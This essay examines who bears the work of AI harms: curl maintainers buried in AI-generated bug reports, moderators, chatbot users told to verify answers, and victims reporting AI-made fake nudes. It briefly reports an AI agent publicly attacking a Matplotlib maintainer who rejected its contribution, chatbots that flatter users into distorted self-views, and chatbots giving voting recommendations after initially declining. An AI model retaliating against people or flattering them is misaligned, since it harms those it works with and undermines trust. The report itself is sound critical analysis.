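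A harmful reply in a health forum can sound caring. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer posts from five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. They collected the forums' written and unwritten norms, then used a second AI model to judge whether each answer followed them. About 85% of the answers avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60% offered reassurance. But 35% were too directive for forums that discourage telling people what to do, and 40% did not fit what the person had asked for.

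To catch that last fault, a moderator has to read the original post closely enough to know what the person needed, because looking for stock phrases won't reveal it. The study used an old model and didn't measure anyone's working time, so it doesn't show how much extra work such replies now cause.

### The curl project, 2025–26

The best record of the burden on maintainers is Stenberg's posts about curl, a program that moves data across the internet. Phones, cars and televisions use it, and Stenberg estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He has been able to work on curl full time since 2019, partly because companies buy support contracts. Many other maintainers are hobbyists, and the typical open-source project has only one maintainer.

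In April 2019 curl began paying rewards of $500 to $10,000 for reports of security vulnerabilities, submitted through HackerOne, a website that manages such programmes. The scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which researchers received more than $100,000 in total. For years, over 15% of reports turned out to be right. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, which Stenberg blamed on "AI slop", on reporters whom AI had misled in less obvious ways, and on reporters who exaggerated their findings.

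A May 2025 report described an attack on curl in convincing technical detail, but it referred to a function that did not exist in the program and included a fake record of a debugging session. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of December 20, 2025 that twelve reports had arrived on HackerOne in one week and none had proved valid. The longest report of the following week was 736 lines long.

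Stenberg first tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also mocked them in public, which helped a little. On January 31, 2026 curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The number of reports dropped in February, but GitHub lacked tools the team needed, such as a way to publish false reports and mark them as invalid. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

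By then the reports were changing. On April 22, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The curl team was confirming 15–16% of reports, about the same share as before the slop, although nearly every reporter now used AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied under the name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", which suggests that ending the rewards did not cause the improvement in quality.

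Good reports were exhausting too. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife said for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In July, the team refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with paid support contracts, so that its members could rest.

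The break did not solve the problem. In October Stenberg described the main maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink of what we can muster". Since October 26 the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers a little more time. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg expected the high volume of reports to continue for several more months.

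### Hours per flaw and hours per week

Nobody has published a measurement of how long the curl team takes to review a report. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, gave two to eight hours as an example in Axios's *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. The table combines his range with rounded figures for curl, so it is an illustration rather than an estimate of the team's actual hours.

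| | 2025: 5% confirmed, 3.5 reports a week | Spring 2026: 16% confirmed, 7 reports a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per confirmed flaw | 20 | 6.25 |
| Review hours per confirmed flaw | 40–160 | 12.5–50 |
| Review hours per week | 7–28 | 14–56 |
| Confirmed flaws per week | about 0.2 | about 1.1 |

The review time per real flaw is the hours per report divided by the share of reports that are correct. At 5%, the team reads 20 reports to find one flaw, which takes 40 to 160 hours. At 16%, it takes 12.5 to 50 hours. The weekly total is the number of reports multiplied by the hours for each, regardless of how many are correct. Better AI output can therefore reduce the review time per real flaw and still leave the maintainer with twice as much to review. If the number of reports doubles, the weekly load stays level only if the time per report falls by half.

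Better reports may be quicker to review, which would bring the 2026 figures down. For example, a reporter who supplies working code that triggers the fault saves the maintainer from writing it. But the table leaves out the work after a flaw is confirmed, when someone has to write the fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. On these figures, the team confirms about six times as many flaws a week as before, so this work would grow much faster than the reviewing. The table also counts only vulnerabilities as useful, though about another 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 identified ordinary bugs worth knowing about.

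False reports waste time that nobody would have spent without the AI system. Fixing a real flaw that AI finds, like the hole Claude found in the university's server, is not strictly a mitigation burden, because the flaw was already there and the maintainers would have wanted to fix it anyway. But they can no longer choose when to do that work, because attackers can run the same tools. A flaw that might have stayed hidden for ten years now needs attention within weeks.

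The surge in reports may be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, another widely used program, replied to Stenberg's April post that AI was clearing out old bugs and that reports should later decline. Stenberg is less sure, because every fix and new feature can introduce new flaws. Seven months on, the reports to curl had not let up, though that is a short time for a program with thirty years of code.

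Smaller projects may find it harder to wait. Even the table's low figure of 14 hours a week is nearly two working days, a lot for one person with another job. Axios reports that slop has mainly hit the best-known projects so far. Robinson estimated that a less popular project used to get about one report a month, so even a few more would greatly increase a volunteer's workload.

### Defences and the people they shut out

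The simplest defence is to ban AI text, as r/WritingPrompts does, but a total ban also excludes people who use AI to express their own knowledge. A moderator of r/AskHistorians saw nothing wrong with, for example, an expert on German history writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it.

On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, after complaints about AI text had left editors "overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still accept a model's minor corrections to their own writing and use AI to translate articles from other languages. But translators must know the original language well enough to check the result, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Someone who knows a subject well but writes poor English can therefore have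 a model make minor corrections to their draft but not rewrite it.

A ban saves volunteers little time if they have to argue over every suspicious text. Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an article immediately if it contains clear signs that nobody checked a chatbot's output, such as a leftover "Here is your article about…", as Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports. An administrator can confirm such a sign in seconds, and few honest contributors are likely to lose work. However, the rule does little against people who remove the phrase before posting.

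Wikipedia's newer guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, shifts the checking to editors who want removed text restored. They must first review the text, which may mean checking that the sources support it and rewriting parts of it. This restores some of the old balance, because the person who wants the text has to work for it. It could also be hard on newcomers whose own writing sounds like a machine's.

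arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules several times. Its computer science section now accepts survey articles and position papers only after peer review, according to The Decoder. That moves the first check to journals and conferences, and it delays authors who wanted early comments. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Experts welcomed that penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

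In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The limit takes little work to apply and can't lead to a false accusation, because nobody has to judge who used AI. However, it delays an honest researcher who finishes three papers at once, and it probably inconveniences a lone author more than a group whose members can take turns submitting. It also restrains only a few prolific people, not a larger number who each send one paper.

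Projects can also use money to filter reports. When curl stopped paying rewards, it removed an incentive to invent flaws, but it also stopped paying skilled researchers for honest work. People often suggest that Stenberg charge a small fee for each report. He has resisted because handling international payments and refunds would be more work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. The July pause was stricter, making anyone without a support contract wait until August, however serious the flaw they had found.

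Even refusing AI contributions can cause trouble for maintainers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting program Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's contribution because the project did not accept contributions from agents. According to Axios, the agent then allegedly published a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day.

### Help from AI companies

AI companies have offered to search maintainers' code for flaws for free, and some of these searches have been valuable. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that examines important open-source programs, to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg praised the report, which included everything needed to reproduce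 the fault. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

Most of what the searches find is less serious. In May, Stenberg received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed with one. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl as part of a collaboration with OpenAI and produced 22 findings, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026.

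The largest batch came on November 5, after curl had signed up for regular scans. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a single email from OSS Scanner that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings needed fixing, but most of those were faults that no user had ever run into. Many came with a suggested fix, though a person usually had to rework it. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

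Free searches help with a part of the job that AI has already made easier, but Stenberg has asked for money to pay more developers. He thinks it should come from companies that use curl in their products. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, gives curl $1,000 a month, far less than a developer's salary. An AI company could also help by having its own staff check and rank findings before sending them. In November, that would have spared curl's maintainers much of the work on 40 claims that they did not accept as vulnerabilities.

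### What moderation software can take over

Software already does much of the routine moderation on Reddit. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, made over five years in 24 subreddits, and found that bots had made 44% of them. Most of these bots follow simple rules, such as removing any comment that contains a certain word. That works well enough for spam and badly formatted posts, which moderators seldom disagree about.

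Moderators reversed or disputed each other's decisions in about one case in seven, and bots were involved in nearly half of these disputes. Typically, a person restored a comment that a bot had removed. Each reversal takes a volunteer's time, and some wrongly removed comments are presumably never reviewed. The disputed cases often concerned trolling or organised attacks from other forums, where a moderator has to judge what the writer meant.

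Alipour and colleagues tested several language models, which did worse on the disputed cases than on the clear ones. The records they used come mainly from political forums and end in November 2022, and newer models may do better. But even a more capable model would face the basic difficulty that experienced moderators disagreed about these comments. The researchers treated the last decision as correct, but in some cases it may only have been the view of whoever acted last.

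*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking a model to apply a forum's rules leaves out much of what moderators do. Volunteers discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and change the rules as the community changes. If a model makes the decisions, volunteers lose the practice that taught them how to judge. The model's developer also sets instructions that take priority over the forum's, so volunteers can't be certain that the model will follow their rules.

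Neumann and colleagues argue that AI should assist moderators and leave the decisions to people, but they did not test this in an experiment. A volunteer facing hundreds of spam posts may reasonably let software delete them unseen. In less obvious cases, software could group similar posts or show an account's history. This would shorten the search for evidence, but a moderator would still have to decide whether to accuse someone.

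## Users told to check the output

Volunteer moderators check forum posts, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so no moderator will notice if it is wrong. The burden of verification is the time and effort a user needs to find out whether an output is correct before relying on it.

Many people now carry this burden. McQue's 2026 NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

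### How companies assign the work

AI companies most visibly ask users to check the output in a line of small print beside the chat. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) gives this line as an example of pushing verification onto users. Gemini users see "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*.

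OpenAI and Anthropic tell users in their contracts to check outputs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) state, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) advise against relying on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy", and warn that wrong answers may look accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity". Under both contracts, users act at their own risk, and the company limits its liability to $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater. Courts may not enforce every such clause. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* include the same duty to check but also promise "reasonable skill and care".

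Companies that build on these models are also responsible for checking the output, and may have to tell their own users to check it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output. In customer terms distributed by the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic requires customers to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently.

Microsoft (2025) went further, stating in its terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." On the same page, Microsoft calls Copilot "your personal AI companion" and sets rules for shopping with it. ITPro reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that the wording needs updating. Because Microsoft offers Copilot for shopping, shoppers who have to verify its product claims carry a burden regardless of the disclaimer.

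Companies refer users to other people for serious questions. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to treat answers as "medical, legal, financial or other professional advice". Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* suggests that anyone who needs help "talk to a trusted adult".

### When checking pays

Checking makes sense when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of a check, the user should check when

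*C* < *p* × *L*.

This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share *d* of errors, the right-hand side becomes *d* × *p* × *L*, so a poor check is worth less effort.

A test before the November 2026 US midterm elections gives realistic values for *p*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner, the group's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Only 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

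If a check takes three minutes and the error rate is 14%, checking is worthwhile whenever acting on a wrong answer would cause the user more than about 21 minutes of trouble. Missing the chance to vote is surely worse than that for anyone who wants to vote, so it makes sense for a voter to check a registration deadline.

Checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and turns up 14 errors, or one about every 21 minutes. About six of these errors could mislead a voter, so finding each of those takes about 50 minutes. The time also depends on which chatbot the voter uses.

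| Chatbot | Wrong or outdated voting answers | Minutes of checking per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 in 3 | 9 |
| Copilot | 1 in 4 | 12 |
| All seven systems tested | 14 in 100 | 21 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| An imaginary, much better chatbot | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes replies to this ranking from Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic says some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of the work through its developer interface, though the nonprofit says it got comparable answers from the website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers.

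The last row suggests that better models may not make users' checks unnecessary. Fewer errors are good for users, but each remaining error takes longer to find. A person who has checked fifty answers and found nothing wrong has a good reason to stop checking, and then nobody will catch a mistake in the fifty-first.

### Why the rule is hard to follow

Users rarely know how often a chatbot is wrong. A voter choosing between two chatbots can't tell if one is wrong three times as often as the other, because neither company shows an error rate next to the answer.

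A wrong answer also looks no different from a right one. In the voting test, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A date two weeks too late is as specific as the right date, so a reader who doesn't already know the deadline has no reason to doubt it.

Some people nonetheless rely on suspicion to decide when to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, which runs public-service campaigns. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 11% said they checked when a result looked odd or contradicted what they knew. The researchers point out that this method fails when the only errors are ones the user can't spot.

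Checking can also mean doing the whole task again. A voter who confirms a deadline on the state's election website didn't need the chatbot to find it. Users often save nothing by asking a chatbot for a plain fact like this, and one person in the survey wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". That isn't true of every task, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A suggested anagram, for example, takes a second to confirm and may take ten minutes to find.

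Checking the output also takes more effort for some users than for others. In the voting test, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A Spanish speaker with little English would have to find another source or ask someone to translate.

### One fix or many checks

When a chatbot gives everyone in a district the wrong deadline, each careful voter has to discover the same mistake. If 10,000 people ask and each spends three minutes checking, they spend 500 hours in total. If the developer needs 40 hours of staff time to correct the answer and test the correction, fixing the answer takes less time once more than 800 people would otherwise have to check it. The fix also protects people who don't check. About a quarter of the answers in Kelley and colleagues' survey came from people who never or rarely check.

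When a user checks an answer and finds an error, the correction usually helps only that user. A voter who looks up the right deadline can change their own plans, but the chatbot still gives the next person the wrong date. Reporting the error could help others, but it is more unpaid work. OpenAI's terms let the company use feedback without paying for it, and Anthropic's have a similar clause. Anthropic may also train its models on a conversation that a user rates, even if the user has opted out of training.

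A developer's fix is not always better than asking users to check the output. Election rules change, and 40 hours spent correcting answers about one deadline does nothing for an error about postal votes. Users also make mistakes that a developer can't correct in advance, such as asking about the wrong state. They will still have to do some checking, even if the developer is careful.

The developer can still make each check quicker. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that searches the web for an answer's statements and marks those where it finds similar or different content. A similar web page doesn't prove a statement true, and Google notes that Gemini may not have used the linked page to write its answer. But if a tool like this saves one minute on each of a million checks, users save more than 16,000 hours.

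Gardner favours a stricter remedy, arguing that systems that can't get simple facts right shouldn't provide them. A refusal could serve voters well if it links to the right official page, but otherwise it leaves them to find the answer themselves. This burden also differs by language. In the voting test, 32% of questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

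### Whether warnings change behaviour

General warnings that AI makes mistakes repeat what most people already know. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Three-quarters of those who answered the question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time, and 13% said "always". People were reporting their own behavior just after answering several questions about AI mistakes, so actual checking is probably less common.

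Experiments suggest that standard disclaimers have little effect. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT, and those who saw the usual notice that it can make mistakes followed its advice about as much as those who saw no notice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

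In a small experiment, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Average trust across 378 ratings was 3.94 out of 5. People rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

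This is weak evidence. Most participants had a master's degree, and the experiment did not record whether anyone checked a fact. The rating of 3.12 for a disclaimer that wasn't there also suggests that people were poor judges of what had influenced them.

Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. It usually develops when a system is right most of the time. The user's attention moves to the next task, and a wrong answer is worded as confidently as the right ones. Blanchard and colleagues add that people seldom question whether a helpful conversation partner is telling the truth unless something prompts them to.

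Failing to check isn't always bias, however. Someone who accepts a chatbot's suggestion for a pub quiz may have judged correctly that little is at stake. It is bias when the person would have checked the same claim from another source, or overlooks evidence in front of them because the chatbot's answer sounds confident. Few experiments can distinguish biased from reasonable failures to check. Of the 18 studies in the review's summary table, only six examine whether people tried to verify anything, and most infer it from the final decision.

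In an experiment on choosing a car, people who searched with a language model reported a better experience than those who used ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. A company that judges its product by user ratings alone, without measuring the accuracy of users' decisions, could miss this problem.

Some more specific help worked. Links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier, but written explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Highlighting a model's lowest-confidence words also changed behaviour. Telling people in advance where a system tended to fail helped them spot errors in three kinds of task.

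Making people think first can also help. In a 2021 nutrition experiment from the review, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some participants either decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received an explanation with each one. They also liked these designs least, which gives companies competing for users a reason to leave them out.

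These results support telling a voter that deadlines are a common source of error and linking to the state's own page. Kelley and colleagues also found that respondents disliked vague statements that AI makes mistakes but welcomed clear instructions to check, and some wanted to know how. However, Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a guide for designers, warns that attempts to reduce overreliance "can backfire" and advises testing them with a product's actual users.

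### A lawyer, a patient and a parent

The duty to check is easiest to defend when the user is a lawyer. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents can look up each case in a legal database and read whether it supports the argument. At ten minutes per citation, checking ten citations takes less than two hours, a small burden compared with a court's penalty or a client's lost case. The lawyer has the training and is usually paid for the time. If the lawyer skips the check and the cases don't exist, the judge and the other side have to spend time searching for them.

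Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations invented by AI tools. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges faulted the lawyers for failing in their professional duty to check the citations and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Even Maitra and colleagues, who object to blaming users for AI's faults, think the penalties are right. They add that punishing the lawyer shouldn't hide the developer's part in making false answers look credible.

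A patient with a health question is much less able to check the answer. They can compare it with a hospital's website, but they can't examine their own abdomen or know which symptom a doctor would have asked about. The recommended check is a visit to a professional, which may mean a fee, a day off work or weeks of waiting. Many people presumably ask a chatbot to avoid that. The checking rule doesn't help them much, because it requires them to estimate how bad the loss could be, and they were asking the chatbot to find out whether the symptom was serious.

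An accurate model may not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, also covered in Blanchard and colleagues' review, members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, naming likely conditions and deciding what care to seek. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. But the gap arose in the conversation, where a user can leave out a symptom or misread the reply, and a warning to check the answer does not address either mistake.

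Some developers have dealt with medical risk by banning requests for medical advice. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the rules that 30 developers set for their users and found that eight explicitly prohibited medical advice. Such a ban makes patients responsible for asking the question as well as for trusting the answer.

Parents have to supervise conversations they usually can't see. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission and, in Europe, to ask the parent to read the terms with them. In September 2025 it added parental controls to ChatGPT. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can block use at certain hours or switch off features such as voice, image generation and memory of earlier chats. The parent can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may send an alert if its software and human reviewers find signs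 of serious danger, such as self-harm.

A teenager may need to ask about something they can't discuss at home, which is a good reason to keep the chats private. But this privacy means the parent can check the settings but not the output. If the company's detection misses a crisis, the parent gets no alert and may assume nothing is wrong. The teenager can also unlink the account, though OpenAI then tells the parent. Or they can open a different chatbot, whose controls the parent would have to learn separately.

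Parental controls are still useful for jobs a parent can do, such as stopping late-night use, but they are a poor remedy for a product that is unsafe for teenagers in ordinary conversation. Maitra and colleagues make this objection to companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. Character.AI reminded users that its characters aren't real people, and Replika warned that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use an app that is misleading enough to need such a warning.

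### Harms no single user can see

A user could check every answer and still miss harms that build up over many answers, none of them wrong on its own. A lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, seeing friends a little less each week. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone may slowly distort their picture of themselves. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that users can't easily detect such gradual changes from inside the conversation, while the developer can look for them across many conversations.

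Suppose one in 1,000 users becomes seriously dependent on a chatbot in a year, and a change to its personality doubles that rate. No individual user could notice the increase. Even someone who became dependent would not know whether the new version was the cause. A developer with a million users would have about 1,000 extra cases in its records, and could compare people who had received the change with people who hadn't yet.

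Differences in how a chatbot treats people are just as hard to see from one account. Before the midterms, NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. Bot Mutiny reports that after a few more prompts, four gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative voter, but none gave one to the independent. A real voter would have seen only their own list or refusal. The test was small, and OpenAI objected that it set out to provoke a particular response. Anthropic replied that in one week of September, requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, a figure that only the company could have produced.

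Outsiders can find some of these patterns by asking a chatbot the same questions many times. The voting study had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October and revealed error rates that no voter could have worked out alone. This method is much less useful for detecting dependence, which develops in long private conversations that outside testers can't read.

Lange concludes that developers have a duty to know. On this view, a developer that could detect a growing harm but doesn't look has already wronged its users, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. Lange wants developers to monitor for slow drift as well as sudden crises, and to decide in advance who will act on a warning sign. If a company argues that monitoring would cost too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to the company should be able to examine the claim and publish their findings.

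The argument rests on the contested idea that a chatbot's developer owes its long-term users something like the loyalty and care a trustee owes a beneficiary. A weaker version, which doesn't depend on this idea, is that telling users to watch for a harm makes little sense when only the developer has the data that would show it. Lange acknowledges that to monitor for dependence, a company has to observe its users more closely, which gives it power over them. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer normally has no record of the conversations, so a slow harm may go unnoticed.

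## Victims who must find and report AI-made images

People who never use AI can also end up having to mitigate its harms. A stranger can copy a photograph from someone's social media page, use a "nudify" program to turn it into a fake nude, and post the result. The person in the picture may first hear of it from a friend. Platforms usually wait for that person to complain, so the burden of redress falls on the victim, who has to find the image, show that it depicts them, choose the right form, wait for an answer, and then search again in case the image has come back.

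A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual image of a real person, photographed or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without that person's consent. AI has made fake ones easy to produce. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), cites a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of deepfake models, 96% of them modified to target and undress women.

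### One report, step by step

A woman who hears that a fake nude picture of her is on X has to search for it under her own name unless someone sends her the link. Harlan and colleagues warn that such searches can push the picture higher in results, because ranking systems may treat them as a sign of interest.

To report an AI-made image on X, a victim opens the post, which means looking at the picture, and taps the three-dot menu. According to X's help page *US Take It Down Act*, she then chooses "Private or Non-Consensual Content" and the option to report under that law. If she has no account, she can use a web form. Either way, she has to identify the post, state that she did not consent to it, sign, and leave contact details.

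X promises to remove a validly reported image within 48 hours and to tell the victim the outcome. According to Harlan and colleagues, X hides the post from her timeline while it decides but leaves it visible to everyone else. She therefore can't tell from her timeline whether the image has been removed. Once it has, she still needs to look for copies posted by other accounts. If the image is also on Instagram or a small forum, she has to learn a new procedure for each site, an example of what Herd and Moynihan call learning costs.

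Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Reddit listed non-consensual intimate media among its main categories. Facebook and Instagram put it under bullying or adult content, and TikTok under violence or sexual content. Snapchat's option was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which doesn't fit a woman whose nudes are fake. Most platforms allowed only one category per report, although a fake nude often comes with other abuse, such as a post giving the victim's home address.

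All seven platforms had some way to report without an account, but Reddit, Google and Snapchat nudged people towards logging in. Snapchat also asked them to report twice, in the app and on the web. No platform gave a clear timetable or a way to ask follow-up questions. These findings cover the design of the forms, not how quickly platforms removed images. Most of the research took place before the new legal duties began in May, while some platforms were still adding forms.

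### Thirteen survivors

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Li, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 Americans who had reported such images. Most of the cases they describe in detail involved real photographs, but victims of AI fakes have to fill out many of the same reporting forms. Of the ten participants who said how long it took before they could stop reporting, three finished within a day and seven needed months or longer, in one case two to three years. Two others were still reporting when interviewed.

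One participant's photos had been stolen from Snapchat and posted on abusive websites. The participant no longer had copies, so they had to visit those sites to take screenshots for Google. The sites kept re-uploading the photos, and the participant filled in Google's form four to six times, about every two or three days. A woman whose pictures appeared on Tumblr waited two weeks for the site to act, and by then other people had copied them elsewhere. She described learning one site's procedure and then finding the pictures on another.

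Sensible precautions could make reporting harder. One participant repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening her, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. On Discord, deleting his messages destroyed the evidence she needed. Server moderators there also banned her for "teen self-endangerment" after she reported someone for soliciting sexual images from her, though a teenage volunteer moderator removed an abuser from her server within a few hours.

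Lawyers helped the few victims who could afford them. Even then, one woman's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who had been sending pictures of her to people she knew.

Li and colleagues interpret these accounts as institutional betrayal, in which an institution that people depend on deepens a trauma by responding badly. This interpretation distinguishes the harm the abuser caused from the harm the platform added. A platform can't undo the first posting, but it can stop asking victims to look at the picture again for every report. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through survivor networks, so the share of bad experiences may be unusually high. They also spoke only to people who had started a report, which leaves out anyone who gave up earlier.

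### An audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) used identical images to test how X treats different kinds of reports. Li, Zhang and colleagues posed as victims, using AI to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They checked with facial-recognition and image-search tools that the faces matched no real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures. The researchers reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright violations and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, then monitored the posts for three weeks.

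| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Extra details the form required | Street address, link to the original, legal declaration | Official identification |

X removed all 25 copyright posts within 25 hours. It took down the pictures of each invented woman within minutes of one another, so it may have made about five decisions rather than 25. Even with so few decisions, five removals against none is unlikely to be chance. If X had acted on five out of ten cases at random, the chance of picking exactly the five copyright cases would be 1 in 252.

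The most likely explanation is legal risk. Li, who led the audit, draws this conclusion in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026): "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, a platform can lose the Act's protection from damages over its users' copying if it doesn't promptly remove material after a valid notice. But in 2024 no federal law required X to remove a nude image of an adult who had not consented, and Section 230, another US law, shielded it from most claims over users' posts.

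The two forms also differed in other ways. An invented woman has no official identification, so failed identity checks might explain some of X's inaction. But X never responded to the nudity reports, whereas in an earlier trial it had asked for more information when a copyright notice was too brief.

The audit covers one platform in 2024, and all five invented women were young and white, so it can't show how X treats other groups. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X might have reacted faster to a picture that thousands of people were sharing. But audience size wouldn't explain the gap between the two sets of posts, since both had similarly small audiences.

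Most victims of AI fakes can't honestly use the faster route, a copyright complaint. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took a photograph, so a woman may own the copyright in a selfie that an abuser fed into a program, but she usually has none in the fake. Even a victim with a valid claim has to give her name and address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

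The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on May 19, 2025, gave victims a legal route that doesn't depend on copyright. Its criminal part bans publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, with some exceptions, and carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The ban covers AI-made images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real pictures.

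Platforms had another year to set up a removal process. A valid notice has four parts:

- the signature of the person depicted, or of someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

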